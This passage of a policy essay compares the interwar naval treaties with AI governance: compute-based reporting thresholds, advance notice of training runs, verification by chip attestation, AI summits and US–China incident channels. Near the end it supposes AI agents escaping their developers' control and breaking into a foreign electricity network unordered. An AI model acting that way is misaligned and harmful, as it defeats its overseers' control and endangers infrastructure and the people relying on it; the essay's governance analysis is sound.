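The expiry of the limits does not explain all of this increase. By 1937 Germany was rearming, Italy had conquered Abyssinia and Japan had left the treaty system, so Britain would have built more in any case. Some navies also began building battleships before the limits ended. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that Italy laid down two in 1934 and France responded with one in 1935.

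Britain laid down the first two of its five battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the building halt ended. It wanted the ships because it increasingly feared Germany and Japan, but only the treaty explains why it began them that day. How long the treaty delayed them is uncertain, but it may have been no more than a year or two.

The end of the limits changed little in the United States. Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size only in 1934 and went beyond it only in May 1938, when 28 senators and 100 representatives still voted against the increase. The limits may even have served as a target. Walsh recalls that senators who supported the 1930 treaty promised to help build the navy up to the strength it allowed, and the act of 1934 made that strength permanent policy. The treaty may have increased American building in the 1930s by giving supporters of a bigger navy a respectable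 figure to ask for.

The selection argument fits the agreements of the later 1930s best. Hall judged that these agreements forbade only what the signatories would not or could not have done anyway.

### Did the treaties hold back the democracies most?

Critics at the time complained that restraint was one-sided. Sir Cyril Cobb chaired Britain's Navy League, which campaigned for a strong fleet. In February 1929, according to the Press Association, he argued that dropping ships as a gesture had failed because most other powers had responded by building more. Walsh wrote that the idea of leading by example had "lulled" Americans to sleep while their navy declined.

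Later critics add that slow American and British rearmament weakened deterrence and gave Japan a reason to attack while it still had the advantage. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper of September 1941, which warned that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn.

Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London in 1930, said that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented the building of warships (Arms Control Wonk). He was right as a matter of law, because a limit of eighteen large cruisers does not stop a country with fewer from building more. In 1936 the United States still did not plan to reach treaty strength until 1942.

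But the hope of further agreements also restrained the democracies. According to Time, Coolidge's budget message of December 1926 requested no money for three cruisers that Congress had already authorised, because he hoped the delay would help bring about a new agreement. The American cruiser bill of 1928 let the president suspend building if the powers agreed on further limits (The Spectator, 1928). As the London conference met in early 1930, the British government defended its decision to drop four cruisers, four destroyers and three submarines from its programmes (Hansard, 1930). Hall finds that the British Treasury regularly cited the prospect of the next conference to argue against new ships.

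The long pause also damaged the industries Britain would need for rearmament. By the end of the 1920s a single combine, Vickers-Armstrong, had a monopoly of heavy guns and armour, and it worked with the Admiralty to retain plant and skilled workers despite very few orders. A lack of orders would have done similar damage without a treaty, but the treaty made that lack certain for a decade.

Even so, the critics blame the treaties for much that voters and legislators wanted anyway. In February 1928, when no treaty limited cruiser numbers, a House committee cut the cost of the administration's post-Geneva programme by nearly two thirds (Papers Past). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study describes an American public so attached to naval reduction that its leaders could ignore how far the fleet had fallen below the treaty limits. As a result, by 1935 the Roosevelt administration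 could not threaten Japan with a building race, as Harding could in 1921.

### How money and assurance worked together

Most of this evidence fits an explanation in which budgets made restraint attractive and the treaty made it safe. Suppose that building a fleet costs a government 10, that being outbuilt by a rival would cost it 15, and that outbuilding the rival would be worth 5. These numbers are invented. The costs to the government are then:

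| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0 | 15 |
| Government builds | 5 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected cost of holding back is 15(1 − *p*), and the expected cost of building is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Holding back is cheaper when *p* is above one half. If debt or recession raises the cost of building to 13, holding back is cheaper when *p* is above one fifth. If building costs 15 or more, holding back is never more expensive, even if the rival is certain to build.

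Berkowitz in effect puts all three governments in the last position, where a treaty adds nothing. France and Italy may have been in that position in the 1920s, but Britain was not in 1919–21. It badly wanted to save money, and it stopped building in the hope that others would follow. When they kept building, it decided to start again, despite its debts. By February 1922, however, the American and Japanese governments had agreed to break up ships in their own yards, where British attachés could watch.

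A treaty could also reassure a treasury more than it should have. The Anglo-German agreement of 1935 set a known size for the German fleet, and Hall thinks this very probably kept Britain from spending more on warships. The extra money might have come partly from the air force that Britain needed in 1940. The German navy was already understating the weight of its battleships, but in Hall's account the agreement still helped Britain because the British believed the agreed total.

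## Advance notice of large AI training runs

The naval treaties depended on an agreed unit, the ton of standard displacement. For advanced AI, the nearest equivalent is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use this number to decide which developers have to report to the authorities. But the United States and China have no agreement to tell each other about their training runs.

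### How to measure a run

A model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips feed it text or other data in small pieces called tokens, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to reduce them. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

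Someone who knows only the hardware can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. The same training run would take about 35 days on 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that run at 40 per cent of that speed. With 100,000 chips it would take three and a half days, at least in principle, whereas a shipyard could not build a cruiser ten times faster by hiring ten times as many men.

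### Telling one's own government

Nearly all the present rules require companies to report training runs to their own government. A foreign rival learns nothing from these reports unless the government passes them on. In naval terms, this is like asking parliament to pay for a cruiser, as opposed to describing the cruiser to foreign diplomats.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total (European Commission, 2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second condition matters because a fast run could otherwise finish before the notice was due. Developers usually know in advance because a large run takes "considerable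 planning", according to the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission is a foreign authority to American companies, so companies will evidently describe their largest models to another government when market access depends on it. But the act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is the kind a rival would most want to know about.

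Neither California's frontier AI law of 2025 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to give notice before a training run. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require companies to tell the federal government about planned training above 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

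Trump's own order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials get access only once the model exists. The order says that it does not authorise a licensing system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a secret test of how well they can carry out cyber operations. The number of computing operations used in training is not a criterion. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it.

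In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. Under his proposal, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little human involvement, by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself.

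How much such a wait would slow a company's progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI safety, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, 90 days without any AI help would set the company back about 45 days. The actual delay would be shorter if older models, which the company could still use, provided most of the help, and longer if the new model was much more useful than they were.

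Amodei's wait would come after training and would give the developer and its evaluators time to examine the model. It has little in common with the four months that the 1936 naval treaty required between giving notice of a ship and laying its keel, which gave foreign governments time to respond. China could read the rule in the published law but could not tell whether American companies were obeying it.

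### Telling a rival

*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives the most detailed case of notice between rivals. Under the agreement it describes, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on covered chips. They would prohibit runs above this threshold unless the developer had declared them and accepted monitoring. Neither country would have to limit the size or number of its runs.

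National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for limited access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

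Daley mentions no naval treaty, but the case resembles the 1936 rules in several ways:

| | Naval treaty of 1936 | Daley's reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Annual programme | All planned ships, by the end of April | None; a declaration for each large run |
| Particulars | Size, guns, speed, engines | No list |
| Waiting period | Four months between notice and keel | Notice before the run, with no number of days |
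| Confidentiality | Recipients keep notices secret until the sender publishes them | The secretariat receives only narrowly specified records |
| Changes | An important design change restarts the wait | No rule |
| Undeclared work | Forbidden | Forbidden above the threshold |
| Checking | Each navy's own sources | Records of chip use, lists of chips, access on request |

Daley designed the case to study verification, not as a draft treaty, so some gaps are natural. The most serious gap in practice would be the lack of a rule on changes to a declared run. Developers can extend a run, restart it from an earlier point or train a finished model further, so without such a rule a company could declare a modest run and then enlarge it. But restarting the four-month wait after every adjustment would make the work nearly impossible, so the wait would probably have to restart only when the total planned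 training rose by an agreed margin. The European method of counting all of a model's training together would help with later additions.

The start of a run is also harder to identify than the laying of a keel. Developers make many small trial runs before a large one, and the large one begins with a command on a computer. A developer could easily give a false starting date, and it would be hard to disprove without the records.

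### Months instead of years

Suppose a company plans to start a 60-day training run on 1 September, and its government must give 120 days' notice, as under the 1936 treaty. A rival would hear by 4 May, 180 days before the run ends. For a battleship that took four years to build, the same notice would have given about 1,580 days' warning. The notice period makes up two thirds of the warning time in the first case and less than a tenth in the second. Navies would have learned of most battleships before completion even without notice, but a rival might not learn of a training run until the model appeared.

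Advance notice is therefore more useful for AI than it was for battleships, but cheating is also more dangerous. A state that began a secret training run could have the finished model within weeks. In Coe and Vaynman's model of monitoring, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises steeply as arming gets faster. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

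Data centres are more like warships than training runs are. They are large, draw a lot of electricity, and take much longer to build than a run takes to complete. A government that learned of a rival's run in May could move chips it already owned to a run of its own, but it could not build a new data centre by October. If governments wanted years of warning, an annual list of planned data centres would match the naval building programmes more closely than any list of runs. Such a list would show how much computing a rival could do, but not what the rival was using that capacity for.

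### What the chips are for

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this difference matters. They examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. Monitors need closer access when the two uses look alike, but that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Warships were in wide use but easy to tell from merchant ships by their size, shape and materials, so navies could rely on their own intelligence gathering. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intensive inspections.

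Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. States failed to reach agreements on almost all of them, including drones and cyber weapons. AI chips seem to belong there, since the same cluster can train a commercial chatbot one month and analyse intelligence the next. Daley is somewhat more hopeful, judging large clusters harder to monitor than missile silos but easier than biotechnology. The clusters need power, cooling, fast connections and thousands of advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers.

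The naval treaties classed ships by tonnage and guns, whatever their owners meant to do with them. A rule for training runs could similarly depend on size, so that a government would have to declare every run above 10²⁶ operations but would not have to prove that a run was civilian. Secrecy would still be a problem, because a monitor would need records from buildings where some of the chips do secret work.

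### A threshold that weakens

A ton of warship stayed roughly comparable from one year to the next, but an operation in training does not, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the computation needed for a given ability halves each year. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations that just covers a dangerous model today would miss an equally dangerous one next year, and after three years developers could build such a model with an eighth as many operations.

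Daley adds that developers can make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This involves no new training run, so there is nothing to declare. A developer could also divide a run among several firms or countries. Monitors would then have to work out which pieces belonged together, even if each firm had kept honest records.

Governments could lower the threshold every year or two, but each cut would cover more ordinary commercial runs and more companies with secrets to protect. Testing what a model can do, as the American order of 2026 provides, would measure the danger more directly. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a threshold based on test results cannot trigger notice before training. The planned amount of computation is probably the best measure available for advance notice. Daley defends it on similar grounds, as a workable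 sign of what is coming rather than a measure of capability.

### Why would the leader agree?

Daley thinks mutual warning could appeal to both sides if both expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, because a warning would only help its rival respond.

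A government's interest in mutual notice depends on how confident it is of being ahead. Suppose it thinks it will surprise its rival with probability *p*, gaining *A*, and will otherwise be surprised, losing *C*. If mutual notice removes both possibilities, the government should want it when (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *pA*. The loss must exceed the gain if the government thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and must be more than four times the gain if it is 80 per cent sure of surprising its rival. Even very high stakes need not prevent an agreement if neither side knows who will win.

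At present the United States has the better reason to refuse advance notice. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The lead is short, but it is consistently American. Amodei supports cooperation with China on AI safety, but wants to combine slower development at home with strict controls on chip exports to China, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. This policy is meant to protect the lead, and advance notice would reduce it slightly.

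The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, takes a harsher view. It argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and because it expects to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. The first claim fits Daley's reasoning, since the country that is behind has more to gain from warnings. The second is an assertion about Chinese intentions, but the difference in domestic enforcement it describes would matter under any treaty. That difference would do less harm under an agreement to give notice than under a limit on training runs, since a government that received false notices could still train any model it wanted.

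Japan had the weaker navy when it refused to give information in 1938, but it expected to lead in the one thing it kept secret, the size of its new battleships. AI developers may behave the same way. A country that is behind overall could still refuse to give notice of the training runs it hoped would put it ahead.

### Proof and exposure

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that the answers would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. The same trade-off between verification and secrecy kept inspectors out of British and American naval bases.

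AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. A rival could use even a series of bare totals to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and could combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity records. It could also store the data and study them again years later with better AI. A government that agreed to share records would therefore have to guess what its rival could learn from them with future AI.

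Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stronger proof, which requires more access. The main evidence comes from negotiations over nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and they could not show how many inspections would be enough. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

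The cycle is plausible, but governments can sometimes escape it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the factory sensor for their 1987 missile treaty. That sensor's task was much easier, though, because it only had to tell one type of missile from another.

### Filters and signed records

People who favour monitoring reply that proof of compliance can be separated from secret information, a property Daley calls "filterability". A monitoring system would reveal whether a site had complied and as little else as possible, and the monitored country could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. This check would reassure the country more than an inspector's promise to ignore everything else in the building.

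One way to do this is hardware attestation. In general terms, each chip keeps a count or coded summary of its computation and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The monitor checks the signatures and learns, for example, that the chips in a cluster took part in no undeclared run above the threshold. The monitor does not see the data or the model. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods that let one side prove a statement like this without revealing the facts behind it.

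These methods are promising, but Daley says it remains conjecture whether filtering would hold up against a hostile state. The recent work Daley cites measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Because attestation doesn't cover chips that a government bought secretly or made without it, Daley's secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips. A rival's intelligence services could also draw conclusions from other sources, which no filter can prevent.

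Daley suggests testing the methods jointly before governments fix their positions. Experts from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used their work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter, and could begin unofficially or as parallel national exercises. This seems worth doing even if no treaty is in sight, since nobody yet knows how small an undeclared training run these methods could detect.

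### What notice alone could tell a rival

A declaration could reduce some fears even without monitoring. A government told in May about a large training run would not have to treat the resulting model in November as a sudden breakthrough or the product of a secret crash programme. It could also ask about the run through diplomats while the developer could still change or postpone it. Washington and Beijing currently have a channel for AI incidents, but neither is required to use it to announce a run.

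Receiving no declaration would be much less reassuring than receiving one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is conducting a secret training run. If the official has only the notice system to rely on, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent, because a country hiding a run and a country with nothing to declare would both send nothing. If monitors would catch half of all secret runs and have found none, the estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. Naval attachés could provide this kind of monitoring for battleships because they could see the hulls. An observer outside a data centre can see the building and perhaps estimate its power use, but cannot tell how large a training run is.

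Advance notice of a training run would not reveal what the model could do, whether its developer could control it, or whether an army would use it. The number of operations used in training is a weaker guide to any of these than a cruiser's guns were to its purpose. Like the notices of 1936, a useful AI notice would probably need some details besides size, such as the planned tests and the conditions for stopping the run. Developers might share those details more readily than their training methods.

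Amodei has in effect published a small notice of this kind. In the November essay, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are so close together. A Chinese official who read the essay would have learned the earliest starting date of one company's run, but not its size, and would have had to take the date on trust.

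## AI summits and US–China talks compared with the naval conferences

A Chinese official who doubted the date Amodei gave could at least have asked an American counterpart about it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. A separate series of international AI summits began in Britain in 2023. The dialogue and the summits are the closest current equivalents of the naval conferences, but governments have not agreed in either to limit what anyone may build.

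### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of the codebreaking school that had read Japan's telegrams in 1930. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

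| Summit | Who signed | Who declined | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement); 16 companies (separate commitments) | China, on the ministers' statement | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Investment, jobs and public benefit |
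| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Development and wider access to AI |

The Seoul summit came closest to setting limits. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold. Ministers at Seoul also agreed to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but that summit produced none. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain declined to sign the summit's statement because it thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

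The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, while the focus moved away from the dangers that had prompted the first one. Downs and colleagues would probably call the later statements shallow, since a government could sign them without changing its plans. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, a century after the naval conference there failed.

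### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two sides then went more than two years without another. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

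Trade negotiators resumed the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting in New York on 20 September between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, where AI came up alongside trade. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

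Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own list of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American list, in which the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI". The lists are otherwise almost the same in substance. In both, the governments promise an incident channel and another exchange of views, which the Americans expected "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. Neither list gives a date for any later meeting.

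The governments disagreed about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, though China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, Wu and Feng (2026) reported for Xinhua.

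### Is anyone answering the incident channel?

The United States and China agreed in September to establish the channel, but it apparently has not opened yet, and they do not seem to have named the offices that will run it. Bessent helped to create it, but a finance ministry would be an unusual choice to handle urgent calls about an out-of-control computer program. The two countries' militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

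It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the US–China channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control.

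If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network without being ordered to, both governments would probably call that an incident. If the company instead lost control of the agent but shut it down before it reached another country, China would want to know, but the United States might regard the escape as a domestic matter and the details as secret. The September texts leave unclear which of these cases the channel covers. The naval treaty of 1922 avoided this problem by letting any party call a conference if it thought changed circumstances affected its security.

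Washington and Beijing already have other emergency lines, but Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that they would not be enough. The people who answer them lack technical expertise, and the link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. China also left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

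### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. It was their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They issued no joint text on AI, and accounts of the meeting differ.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum guardrails for AI would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. In the Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for better coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account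 does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

On American television the next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule is broader, and a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break it but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

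It would be hard to check in any case, because a foreign observer who could count battleships cannot see whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so each could later hold the other to the same words.

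It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November under the AI dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview, as AsiaOne reported it, mentions a separate session. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

### How the talks compare

| | Naval conferences, 1921–1936 | AI summits | US–China AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
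| Legal duty to meet again | Yes, under the treaties of 1922 and 1930 | None; a new host volunteers each time | None; a date for the next exchange only |
| Membership | Mainly the five largest naval powers | From 28 countries to more than 80, with companies attending | The two leading AI powers |
| Numerical limits on the table | Tonnage, gun calibre and numbers of ships | None; companies choose their own risk thresholds | None |
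| Expert preparation | Naval staffs, with diplomats leading in 1929 | An international scientific report | Trade officials lead; technical preparation unclear |
| Information exchanged | Details of ships, under treaty | Research findings and companies' safety policies | Views on risks and benefits; incident reports planned |
| Link to wider disputes | Strong in 1922, weaker later | Weak | Strong, through trade and chips |

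The AI summits have better scientific preparation than the US–China talks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit. Its contributors have no comparable interest to protect, unlike the admirals at Geneva in 1927, who were defending their own fleets. But the scientists do not negotiate, and most of the governments at the summits have no frontier models to limit. The US–China talks include the two governments whose restraint would matter most.

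The US–China talks are linked to trade, which could help or hurt them. In 1922 Japan accepted a lower battleship ratio partly because it got a freeze on Pacific bases in return. The United States and China could try a similar exchange, perhaps of chips for information about large training runs. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Bessent defended the controls, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

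Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is limited and both sides get something useful from it. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two navies discuss safety at sea. A narrow dialogue is less likely to collapse over a tariff dispute, but it also gives the negotiators less to trade.

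### The case for meeting before there are limits

The delegates at Washington had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage before they could set a meaningful limit on it. American and Chinese officials have no shared definition of an AI incident, and the most convincing reason to start early is that writing one during a crisis would be hard. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the talks to build a common understanding before anyone negotiated specific outcomes. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models.

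Former American officials think the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, which may make both delegations more guarded.

Regular use would also make an emergency line more informative. Suppose Chinese software attacks an American network, and an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. The official calls Beijing. Assume that a guilty government would answer 30 per cent of such calls. The official's new estimate depends on how often an innocent one would answer:

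| How often an innocent government answers | Estimate of guilt after an answer | Estimate after no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of calls | 8% | 64% |
| 40% of calls | 16% | 23% |

These invented numbers illustrate the value of answering calls regularly. An official learns little from whether a call is answered if many calls go unanswered. When the other side usually answers, an answer is reassuring, but silence becomes alarming, even if the cause is a broken telephone or an official at the other end who is afraid to speak without permission.

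Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking. But China has often broken off contact when it was most needed. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. China also cancelled the meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren recommend, and they resumed only in 2024.

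The naval record gives this argument limited support. Japan came to London in 1935 because it was obliged to meet, and it withdrew a month later. The Geneva talks of 1927 increased distrust, and the 1930 agreement depended on Britain lowering its demands. Regular meetings gave governments a chance to act on changes in policy, but there is little sign that the meetings caused those changes.

### The case that such meetings only look like restraint

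The New Delhi declaration and Trump's undefined guardrails set no limits that a training run could violate, whereas a new American battleship on the slipway in 1925 would have visibly breached the Washington treaty. Without limits, each government can claim to be cooperating while it builds as fast as it likes. In 1937, nineteen governments met in Brussels, exchanged views and reaffirmed a treaty, but Japan kept fighting in China.

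The appearance of restraint could also do harm, because voters who believe that the two presidents have agreed on guardrails may press less hard for domestic laws. In the late 1920s, governments similarly postponed building cruisers because they hoped for another naval agreement. There is no direct evidence yet that the AI talks have delayed a law, and Trump already opposed strong regulation before Shenzhen. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described him as resisting curbs in September.

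Still, the argument fits the summits better than the incident channel. The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, not to slow AI development, so it could work even while both countries raced ahead. Lawfare argues for hotlines on these grounds, as a second layer of defence for when prevention fails.

The Seoul commitments are also a partial exception. Many of the companies published safety policies, and California later made such policies compulsory for large developers. The voluntary commitments may have made that law easier to pass, although the companies still set their own thresholds. The sceptics seem right that these meetings have not restrained the governments, but this is a weak reason to stop holding them.

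### Companies own the models

Charles Evans Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen unfinished ships in 1921 because his government owned them. To offer to cancel a training run at Anthropic or OpenAI, Trump would need the company's consent or some legal power to stop the run. Companies also own most of China's leading models, though the state has more ways to control them.

The naval treaties bound private shipyards through the governments that signed. Those yards built warships to order, so a government saved money by cancelling one. AI companies build models to sell. A company that stops building them loses revenue unless its rivals stop too, and its government saves little because investors were paying most of the cost. Financial pressure helped bring the naval powers to Washington, but it largely discourages an agreement to limit AI.

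AI companies also take part in the talks more openly than shipbuilders did. In 1927 American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist to work against a treaty at Geneva, while at the Seoul summit AI companies signed commitments themselves. Their participation is useful because they know far more about their models than diplomats do. But a company's signature does not bind its government, and a new owner or chief executive can abandon the company's commitments.

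Private ownership matters most for the incident channel, because a company will often know about an incident before its government does. An AI agent loose in a foreign network could do its damage within hours, but Beijing might not hear about the incident for five days. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and even if state officials then told Washington at once, Washington might have to give 48 hours' notice for a call on the existing defence line.
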